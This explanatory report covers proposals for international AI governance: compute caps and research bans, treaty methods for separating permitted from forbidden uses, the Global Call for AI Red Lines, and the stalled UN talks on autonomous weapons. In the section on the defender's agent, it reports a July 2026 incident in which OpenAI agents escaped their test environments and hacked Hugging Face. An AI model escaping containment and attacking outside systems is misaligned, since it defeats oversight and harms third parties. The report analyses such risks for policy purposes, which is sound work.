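The weakness of moving in stages is that AI development continues in the meantime. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk he gave before the paper came out, Aaron Scher compared waiting to driving towards a cliff in fog. His team also argues for acting quickly because, while the most capable models are still harmless, a treaty can let people use them freely and concentrate on new training. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments must also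 control how people run it, which requires far more intrusive monitoring.

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter of 28 July 2026 from employees of AI companies, makes a milder request. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which means work on AI that AI systems do themselves. According to the programmer Simon Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier companies signed it. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

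The letter's immediate request is that governments develop the means to slow down. It names no cap and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, does not ask for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads it as a request to prepare mechanisms for later use, and says it shows that many employees expect automated research to accelerate soon.

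Competition is the reason to involve governments. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this competition as a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone loses ground to the others, so each keeps going. A treaty could change companies' incentives if it covered all the serious competitors.

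A treaty could set the pace of AI development by letting its cap on training computation rise in agreed steps. If each year the cap doubled and better methods cut the computation needed for the same result by two-thirds, the largest training run could become six times as effective annually. That would still be a slowdown. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five each year, which implies a twelvefold to fifteenfold yearly gain with the same improvement in methods. Parties that wanted a slower pace would have to restrict research as well, or set much smaller steps.

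### Is computation the right thing to limit?

Critics of compute thresholds argue that computation is a poor measure of danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker wrote in 2024 that the relationship between the two is uncertain and changes quickly. A very large model that forecasts the weather may be harmless, while a small one trained on data about viruses could help someone make a weapon. Newer models also get better results by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a limit on training compute does not capture.

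Scher and colleagues agree that a limit on abilities would be better, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A developer can estimate the computation in advance, and an inspector can check it. This is a strong argument for basing a rule on computation if the rule has to apply before training begins. The agency they propose would also test models trained in the middle range, and could lower the thresholds if these models were more capable than expected.

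Exemptions can allow the harmless weather model, but the cap would not cover the small virus model. The draft can still serve its purpose despite this gap, because it is meant to prevent superintelligence, which the team expects to need a great deal of computation under current methods. However, a treaty of this kind could not replace rules on dangerous uses. The team also concedes that its plan depends on AI progress continuing to require large amounts of computation, and that longer computing when models are used may be an early sign that this is changing.

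### Is the cap too low?

Training runs of 10^24 FLOP were already unremarkable when Scher and colleagues chose that limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released openly in 2025, about 5 × 10^24. The treaty would forbid a newcomer from training models like these, which other developers were already giving away.

Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly to leave room for better methods. At the threefold rate, a cap at the level of DeepSeek-V3 would have left about one year less room. They also point out that states have agreed to limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 committed the United States and the Soviet Union to phasing out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads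 each.

These precedents show that governments will sometimes give up capacity, but they don't quite match this draft. The navies and nuclear powers destroyed their own excess weapons, whereas the draft would let owners of large models keep using them and stop only those who had not yet built one. A country with no large model of its own might see the cap as a way of protecting American and Chinese companies. Models whose files are already public can't be destroyed, as the team could point out, but the unfairness would remain.

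### What would the world give up?

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would sacrifice useful technology and impose costs on industry and financial markets. People could keep today's models, and developers could still build specialised ones, for example to read medical scans. But the cap would delay better general-purpose models, potentially for decades, and these might help doctors, engineers and teachers in ways that nobody would think to request an exemption for.

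Much more money is also at stake than in earlier treaties that restricted an industry, so governments would face far richer opponents. In his talk, Scher compared the market for the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned, about $10 billion at the time, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a company's value, unlike the size of a market, reflects many years of expected profits.

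The team answers that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the loss. In a 2023 survey that it cites, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more, assuming AI came to outperform people at every task. The majority gave a lower figure. To someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand, the same treaty would seem to give up a great deal to avoid a very small risk. The disagreement over benefits is therefore largely about the size of the risk, and the treaty's wording cannot settle it.

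### Are research bans illiberal?

A ban on research restricts scientists' freedom to study and publish, which free societies normally protect. It also gives governments a reason to monitor scientists. Verification under the draft could include interviews with people who used to work on restricted topics, checks on where they are employed, and auditors placed inside companies. The number of people affected depends on how broadly officials apply these measures. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

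The team says it also dislikes the idea but defends it as the only way to keep the cap from weakening. It argues that states already restrict some research. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The United States also controlled the export of encryption methods until the 1990s. Scientists have sometimes restricted their own work, as when biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed to avoid the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

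The legal precedents are weaker than they first appear, as Scher said in his talk. The US government tried in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates freedom of speech. A later challenge to the encryption controls also ended without a binding decision. Nuclear secrets also don't closely resemble AI research, because governments developed most nuclear weapons knowledge in secret, while AI researchers have published their methods for years and many work for private companies in several countries.

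The team's other reply is that the alternative would be worse for freedom. If one company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with very little public oversight. This is a serious argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but for others the treaty would mean a real loss of liberty in return for protection against a danger that may never arrive. It would also give new surveillance powers to governments that already abuse the ones they have.

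The ban also might not work in practice. A large secret training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new idea almost unnoticed. Scher called checking compliance with the research ban one of the plan's weak points. He also warned that checking would get much harder if AI systems took over most of the research, because interviewing scientists would then reveal little. Governments would have to find out what the existing models were working on.

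## How could a treaty separate permitted from forbidden uses?

A treaty that capped training runs would still leave many capable models in use, so states would also have to agree on what people may do with them. This is hard because most leading models are general-purpose. A language model that writes convincing fraudulent emails also writes ordinary business letters, and banning it would stop both. Older weapons treaties rarely faced this problem. An anti-personnel mine has hardly any civilian use, so the states that wrote the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty could forbid the mine itself.

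Three cases illustrate the problem:

- A laboratory uses a model to predict which mutations would help a flu virus escape current vaccines, so that it can prepare better ones. An attacker could use the same predictions to design a more dangerous virus.
- Police run face recognition on the cameras at a railway station to find a missing child. The next day, they use the same system to identify people on their way to a demonstration.
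- A hospital hires a security firm whose AI agent searches the hospital's software for flaws. If the firm pointed the agent at another hospital without permission, the agent would be preparing a break-in.

Developers usually see what a user asks for but not why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company receives a million questions a year about altering viruses, and that ten come from attackers. Its filter catches 90% of the attackers' questions and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest, so it blocks nine of the ten but also refuses about 10,000 legitimate questions. A stricter filter might block the tenth, but it would refuse more legitimate questions. A treaty that only required governments to prevent misuse would leave each country or company to choose its own trade-off.

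### Listing forbidden acts

The simplest method is a list. Article 5 of the AI Act, an EU regulation rather than a treaty, lists forbidden AI practices. One entry prohibits systems that build face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". A developer can tell in advance whether its product does this, and a court can decide this without considering motives.

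However, a list covers only the uses its drafters thought of. Parties could put it in an annex and update it, but they would have to agree on each change, and people trying to evade the rules could look for gaps in the list.

### Testing the purpose

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention separates permitted from forbidden uses by purpose rather than relying on a list of chemicals, because many ordinary chemicals can kill and chemists keep finding new ones. Article II counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", a rule lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry and medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, military purposes that do not depend on poisoning people, and law enforcement. A waterworks may therefore keep chlorine to purify water, but the same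 chlorine is a chemical weapon if its owner intends to gas people with it.

Intentions are hard to prove, so Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention also requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit its stated purpose. A government with tonnes of nerve agent cannot plausibly claim to be testing gas masks, which requires only small amounts.

The convention also has lists, called schedules, which mainly determine what governments declare and inspectors check. When deciding whether a chemical belongs on Schedule 1, the strictest list, the parties consider whether anyone has developed or used it as a weapon, and whether it poses a high risk for other reasons, such as a structure close to that of a listed chemical (OPCW, 2019). A chemical that is on no schedule is still illegal as a weapon. The nerve agent that poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 was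 unlisted at the time, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. The parties added its family to the schedules a year later.

### Guaranteeing peaceful use

A treaty can also promise its parties that they will keep the benefits of a technology. Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), protects "the inalienable right of all the Parties" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. This was part of a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them.

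Many governments worry about being shut out of AI. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed that groups of countries share pools of AI chips. A treaty that guaranteed access to AI could persuade these governments to accept prohibitions in return.

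The guarantee cannot define the prohibitions, though, because Article IV protects only activities that conform with the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. Governments also disagree about what it covers. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) claims a right to a full national fuel cycle, which would include enriching uranium. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb, and the United States has long denied that the treaty grants a right to enrich.

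### The pathogen

Suppose a treaty's list of forbidden uses included "using AI to make a virus more transmissible or better at escaping vaccines". A vaccine laboratory might break this rule by designing viruses to test its vaccines against, while an attacker could get AI's help to grow and spread an unaltered virus without breaking it.

A purpose test would in principle classify the laboratory and the attacker correctly, but inspectors could not look for excessive quantities as they can in chemistry, because a single file with a virus design is enough for a vaccine project or an attack. Parties would need other evidence, such as whether the laboratory has a biosafety licence and whether its questions to the AI system fit a registered project. Companies could then limit the most sensitive abilities to approved users, but this would shut out some honest researchers without the right paperwork.

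A guarantee of access for peaceful uses could make forbidden uses harder to prevent. A state could demand an unrestricted model for its vaccine programme and call any refusal discrimination. If the supplier handed over the model file, it could not reliably take it back. The treaty could instead promise access to a model on the supplier's servers, where the supplier could cut off misuse, but the state would then depend on a foreign company. French President Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

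### The crowd

The EU's list also restricts live face recognition by police in public places. Police may use it to search for a missing child, with prior authorisation except in emergencies, but normally not to scan everyone on the way to a demonstration. Looser rules apply if police record the crowd and run the software later, although demonstrators lose their anonymity either way. Police still need a link to a criminal offence, but at a demonstration this might be something as minor as blocking a road.

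A purpose test modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would do worse, because law enforcement is one of the convention's permitted purposes. Police may use tear gas against rioters, although the convention forbids its use as a method of warfare. This exception makes some sense in a treaty meant mainly to keep poison out of war, but it would leave a large gap in a treaty on surveillance. Police are among the main users of face recognition, and a government could describe almost any scan as policing.

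A guarantee of peaceful use would not protect the demonstrators either. Tracking them is peaceful in the sense that it is neither warfare nor weapons work, so a government could cite the guarantee when buying the system from abroad. A narrowly worded list is the best of the three methods here, but it would work better if it banned identifying people, whether live or from recordings, because of their political activity.

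### The defender's agent

Most countries already make it a crime to enter a computer system without permission. A treaty that applied the same rule to AI agents would permit the hospital's own agent and forbid the attack on the other hospital. However, an attacker could obtain a copy of the software both hospitals use, let the agent search it on a private computer and sell the flaws it found, without entering anyone else's system. A ban on such searches would also stop the security firm from looking for flaws.

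A purpose test would protect the firm because its work is defensive, but an intelligence service could also claim to be doing defensive work while collecting flaws for later attacks. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the line between civilian and military uses of technology was blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

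Agents can also cause harm that nobody intended. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) summarises the account of the incident by the UN's scientific panel on AI. OpenAI intended to test the agents, so it probably would not have broken a rule based only on human intentions.

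Under a guarantee of peaceful use, hospitals in poorer countries could get an AI agent they badly need. But their governments would also get its offensive abilities, unless the supplier kept the agent on its own servers.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A treaty could deal with unintended harm by regulating what systems do, as well as how people use them. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the UN in September 2025, defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign.

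More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the OPCW. Some employees of AI companies have also signed, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

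The signatories ask governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but the text they signed contains no specific prohibitions. The organisers give examples separately and say the campaign does not focus on endorsing any of them.

| Type | Subject | What the example would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Nuclear weapons | Leaving launch decisions to AI |
| Use | Autonomous weapons | Killing people without meaningful human control |
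| Use | Surveillance | Mass surveillance, and scoring people on their social behaviour |
| Use | Impersonation | Deceiving people into thinking that an AI system is human |
| Use | Children | Generating sexual abuse material or manipulating minors |
| Use | Persuasion | Manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts |
| Behaviour | Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
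| Behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help people develop such weapons |
| Behaviour | Self-replication | Developing or deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation |
| Behaviour | Shutdown | Developing systems that people could not switch off immediately after losing control of them |

A government or a person breaks a rule on use by using a system in a forbidden way, while a developer breaks a rule on behaviour by building or releasing a system with a forbidden ability, even if nobody has misused it. Courts would not need to examine motives, but the wording would still matter. For instance, the example on cyberattacks concerns the "uncontrolled release" of agents, and lawyers could argue about whether an escape during a test, such as the one in July, counts as a release.

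Rules on behaviour are also hard to apply to general-purpose models. Any model that explains virology well gives some help to people trying to develop biological weapons, as does a good textbook. Negotiators would have to decide how much help is too much, for example by comparing what beginners achieve using the model with what they achieve using an ordinary internet search.

The organisers held six workshops with officials, researchers and campaigners, and report that the same six subjects came up in each: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is encouraging, although people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already. Mass surveillance is not among the six, even though it appears in the organisers' own examples. In 2021 UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation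 against it with the support of all 193 member states, including China, whose police still use face recognition widely. The recommendation is non-binding, which helps explain why so many governments accepted it.

### The missed deadline

The organisers' plan was less ambitious than the text people had signed. They hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and refine them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July, and that a UN resolution or a group of ministers would open negotiations on a binding treaty by the end of the year.

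Governments did not agree on red lines for AI in late 2026. On 7 September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged them to do so and to agree on independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). Two weeks later, 22 political leaders endorsed a non-binding call for control of frontier models, but it did not define the abilities that would trigger intervention (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). In November, France, five other countries and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which contains no shared limits on risk (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed the September statement or was among the original signatories in Paris.

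dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that on 23 November, with just over five weeks left in 2026, Guterres was still asking states to "begin discussions" on a common framework for managing AI risks. He wanted them to develop it within a year, which would move the date to late 2027. Two days earlier, states had extended their talks on autonomous weapons to 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

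The American position makes a quick agreement unlikely. Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States would not accept any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times. The campaign's managers have narrowed their immediate request. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they and other groups asked governments above all to limit recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself) and to open negotiations on common thresholds.

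### Does AI need its own list?

Some lawyers argue that a new list of forbidden uses is unnecessary because existing law already covers the worst ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop such weapons by any means, including with AI. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that humanitarian law, the law that protects people in war, applies to all weapons, including future ones. Human rights treaties protect privacy and peaceful assembly, and the Council of Europe's AI convention builds on those rights.

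This approach is practical because many states have already accepted the duties and nobody has to define AI. A new list of forbidden uses could backfire if governments argued that anything missing from it was permitted. Drafters could reduce that risk with a clause stating that all other obligations still apply.

Existing law is much weaker on the use of face recognition on crowds. The UN's main treaty on civil and political rights prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, which leaves a government plenty of room to defend the practice. China signed that treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it. A specific ban would be clearer, but the governments that rely most on surveillance have the least reason to accept one.

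In the pathogen case, another ban on biological weapons would add little. A more useful rule would require states to make developers test their models and restrict dangerous abilities before release. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids helping others make these weapons, but it is unclear whether a company that publishes a general-purpose model has helped everyone who later misuses it. The convention also has no inspectors, and a list of AI uses would not change that unless it provided for them.

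New rules would add the most where existing law barely applies, as with systems that copy themselves or resist being switched off. They could also make political promises binding. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed, without a treaty, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A successor could drop that promise more easily than a treaty obligation.

### National exceptions

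A clear prohibition achieves little if each state can decide when it applies. GPPi expects exemptions for national security and private companies to weaken the Council of Europe convention. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A government could therefore ask its security service, instead of the police, to scan the station. If the police then used the results, the Act should apply, but outsiders would struggle to find out because security services seldom publish what they do.

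Companies could also get round the rules by moving work between countries. If one party banned face recognition at demonstrations and another allowed it for public order, a company could analyse footage from the first country in the second. A treaty could stop this by also covering services that companies provide from abroad.

Exceptions do less damage when all parties share them, because the parties can argue about their meaning and narrow them together. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a drug-like gas into a Moscow theatre where armed militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died. Russia maintained that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not prohibit the gas. It took until 2021 for the parties to decide, with Russia voting against, that spraying chemicals of this type was inconsistent with the treaty's exception for law enforcement.

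## Why is there still no treaty on autonomous weapons?

Governments have debated a ban on autonomous weapons for much longer than a ban on any other use of AI. In 2013 they put the subject on the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The treaty has 128 parties, and its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. In November 2026 the parties gave themselves two more years to write an instrument on autonomous weapons, but they did not decide whether it would be binding.

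### What makes a weapon autonomous?

The pilot of a remotely operated drone watches a video feed, chooses a target and fires. A person only has to switch on an autonomous weapon. It then finds a target by comparing what its sensors detect with a stored description, and attacks without anyone approving the strike, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The person who launched it may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

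An autonomous weapon can look identical to one whose target a human chose. Some drones in the war in Ukraine can keep flying towards a target after jamming has cut the radio link to the pilot. If the pilot had already picked that target, a human still made the choice, but if the software can look for a new target once the link is gone, the drone is an autonomous weapon.

Autonomous weapons do not need AI. Since about 1980, some warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles on their own, because a crew might react too slowly. AI lets a weapon recognise a wider range of targets, but it can also make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

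### Banning some and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, would ban weapons that target people directly and weapons whose effects their users cannot predict. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed that other autonomous weapons be allowed to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and military radars. A civilian truck would not qualify, because it becomes a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, which a sensor can hardly detect.

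The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Whether attackers can meet these duties with an autonomous weapon depends heavily on where they use it. Software that mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks would do little harm in an empty desert, but in a town with 1,000 civilian vehicles it could attack about 20 of them. How long the weapon operates matters too. If a commander sends a drone to search a valley for tanks for six hours, an ambulance might stop beside a tank in the fifth hour. A pilot might wait, but the drone would probably attack unless its designers had foreseen the situation. Many proposals therefore limit the area and duration of an attack, so that the commander's original judgement is still sound when the weapon strikes.

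Campaigners say all these rules should secure "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, argues that nobody can be properly responsible for an attack without it. In a March statement, the coalition called users' "functional understanding" of a weapon a key part of such control (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Users need to know what will trigger an attack, and enough about the place to judge whether an attack would be lawful. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets every 20 seconds, with no time to check any of them, takes part in the decision but has little control over it.

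The phrase does not specify how much control is enough. American officials have preferred the term "human judgment", and a 2023 US military directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels" of it. A commander could arguably meet that standard by thinking carefully before launch and not intervening afterward.

### Thirteen years of talks

The CCW parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to all of them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. In 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for the "elements of an instrument", leaving open whether that instrument would be a treaty or a set of guidelines.

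Consensus means that the parties adopt a decision only if none objects, so a single government can block what the other 127 want. That government can also use procedure to delay the work. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

The expert group's last session ended on 4 September 2026. With a day and a half left, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft that omitted one of the paragraphs on prohibitions. He explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" there because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). Switzerland's delegate called the remaining text the minimum and warned against further cuts, but more followed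 before the group adopted it.

The table below compares earlier drafts with the adopted text. It draws on the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of what delegates said four days later at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Text adopted on 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit | An explicit prohibition on using them | General rules of the laws of war |
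| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Required | Left out, but people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects |
| Major changes to a weapon's mission or targets | A human must authorise them | Left out |
| Legal review after someone modifies a weapon | Included | Left out |
| Role of humans | Control and judgement, with detailed measures | Control and judgement, with fewer measures |

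The experts did agree on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, after failing to do so for a decade. A provisional version in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. The experts also agreed that people must keep control and judgement over the use of force, and cannot pass responsibility for it to a machine.

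Governments already read the references to control and human judgment differently. According to the United Nations, Türkiye's delegate told the group that they created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots wants to base a treaty on very similar words.

### What the governments wanted next

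At the preparatory meeting on 8 September, Russia's delegate argued most bluntly against a treaty. He said he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions because existing law already applies to weapons that use AI. He claimed that autonomous weapons had large advantages and could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

The American delegate was more positive about the group's work, praising the agreed description and asking for several more years of talks, with more sessions each year, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The delegate did not reject an instrument, but gave no date for one and did not support a binding text. Israel's delegate stressed that the September outcome did not prejudge the nature of any instrument, and offered to continue the discussion within the CCW.

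Austria's delegate replied that another mandate to deliberate would not solve anything, and complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil's delegate also called further deliberation unacceptable and asked for a binding protocol to the CCW. The ICRC's representative said repeatedly that the experts' mandate was finished, and argued that the only sensible next step was to create the instrument whose elements the experts had written. The representative added that states could settle the missing prohibitions during the negotiations.

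Singapore's delegate said that many states regard binding law as the gold standard, but that a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries that build and use these weapons stayed out. He therefore favoured more technical work first.

### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an autonomous weapons instrument, according to Anews. They voted in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states discuss disarmament and a majority is enough to pass a resolution. Support had stayed high as the resolutions became more demanding. The first, which stressed the urgency of the problem and asked governments for their views, passed in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. Russia and India voted against it, China and Israel abstained, and the United States voted in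 favour. The 2025 resolution, which looked ahead to negotiations, passed by 156 votes to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

The committee's vote could not oblige the CCW's parties to negotiate. They met in Geneva on 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference, where Brazil, Austria, New Zealand and four other countries proposed talks on a binding agreement (NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026)). By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, by the campaign's own count (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

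The conference ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop". The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down and complained that governments had shut observers out of many discussions.

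Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts must now produce an instrument by a set date, instead of possible measures or elements. However, Guterres and the ICRC's president had called in 2023 for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The new mandate also leaves the experts to write rules before anyone knows whether those rules will be law. They will have to choose between "shall" and "should" in almost every paragraph, and they have already lost one paragraph over that choice. If they still work by consensus in 2028, any government that opposes a binding protocol can block the group from recommending one.

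### What the United States and China have promised each other

Outside the CCW, the presidents of the two leading AI powers, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise covers only that decision, and neither country has to let the other check its compliance. It also leaves room for AI in earlier steps, such as judging whether a radar signal is a missile.

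A year later the First Committee approved a resolution demanding human control and oversight of AI in nuclear command systems. The United Nations reported that the vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and that the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and Israel were among those against. The United States may have supported the principle and objected to other parts of the resolution, but its vote suggests that it did not want other countries to turn the principle into a general demand.

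Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding when they met in China in November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks includes this.

An unwritten promise can bind a state. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given orally to a Danish diplomat. But the court had the minister's own note of the conversation, whereas here the public has only one side's summary. The reported wording is also vague, because a human is "involved" if an officer approves each strike, but perhaps also if an officer wrote the targeting rules months earlier. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank,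 told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

### Which explanation fits best?

For years the lack of an agreed definition was a plausible reason for the delay. The American delegate said on 8 September that a description had "long eluded" the group, partly because states feared covering too many weapons or too few. The group then agreed on one, but the United States and Russia still opposed binding rules two months later. Negotiators would still have to draw the line between banned and regulated weapons, but that is normally done during negotiations, and Norway's delegate said the September text was enough to start them.

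Verification is difficult because a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one, so inspectors would learn little by counting drones. But none of the governments that spoke on 8 September gave this as a reason to wait, and the CCW's parties banned blinding lasers in 1995 without providing for inspections.

The weapons' military value explains more of the reluctance to agree a treaty. Russia's delegate openly cited their advantages, and India's asked others to remember that states face "different security realities". Jamming makes autonomy more attractive, since a drone that needs no radio link is harder to stop. A reluctant government could decline to join a protocol, but it may still want to prevent one because a treaty could make its weapons harder to export, put off its allies and perhaps contribute to customary law that binds everyone.

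Opponents of a treaty say new rules are unnecessary because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. If so, repeating that prohibition for autonomous weapons should have been easy, yet it was dropped from the text. Brazil's delegate said the missing language came from existing law. Some governments may have feared that new wording would change the meaning of old duties, and the chair did mention terms on which lawyers disagree. That worry would justify careful drafting, but it is a weak reason to refuse negotiations altogether.

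The consensus rule gives a few reluctant states a veto. It doesn't explain why they are reluctant, since states agreed to the ban on blinding lasers and the September text under the same rule. Without the rule, the majority could have started negotiating years ago, but the result would probably have been a treaty without the United States and Russia. The best explanation is therefore that reluctant states see military value in these weapons, and the consensus rule lets them block a treaty. Supporters of a treaty share some of the responsibility, because they could have negotiated in another forum and have so far chosen to stay in this one.

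### Could supporters leave the CCW?

Opponents of landmines faced a similar choice in 1996, when the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to sign a complete ban by the end of the following year. They negotiated outside the CCW, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997.

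The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it helped to make anti-personnel mines disreputable. The legal trade in them almost disappeared, and the United States largely stopped using them. The treaty's weakness showed in 2025, when five European countries that border Russia gave notice that they would leave because they did not want to give up mines while a hostile neighbour kept them.

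Supporters could also go through the UN General Assembly, which Stop Killer Robots named before the conference as a possible forum. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, is a precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text in March 2013, and the Assembly adopted it by majority vote a few days later.

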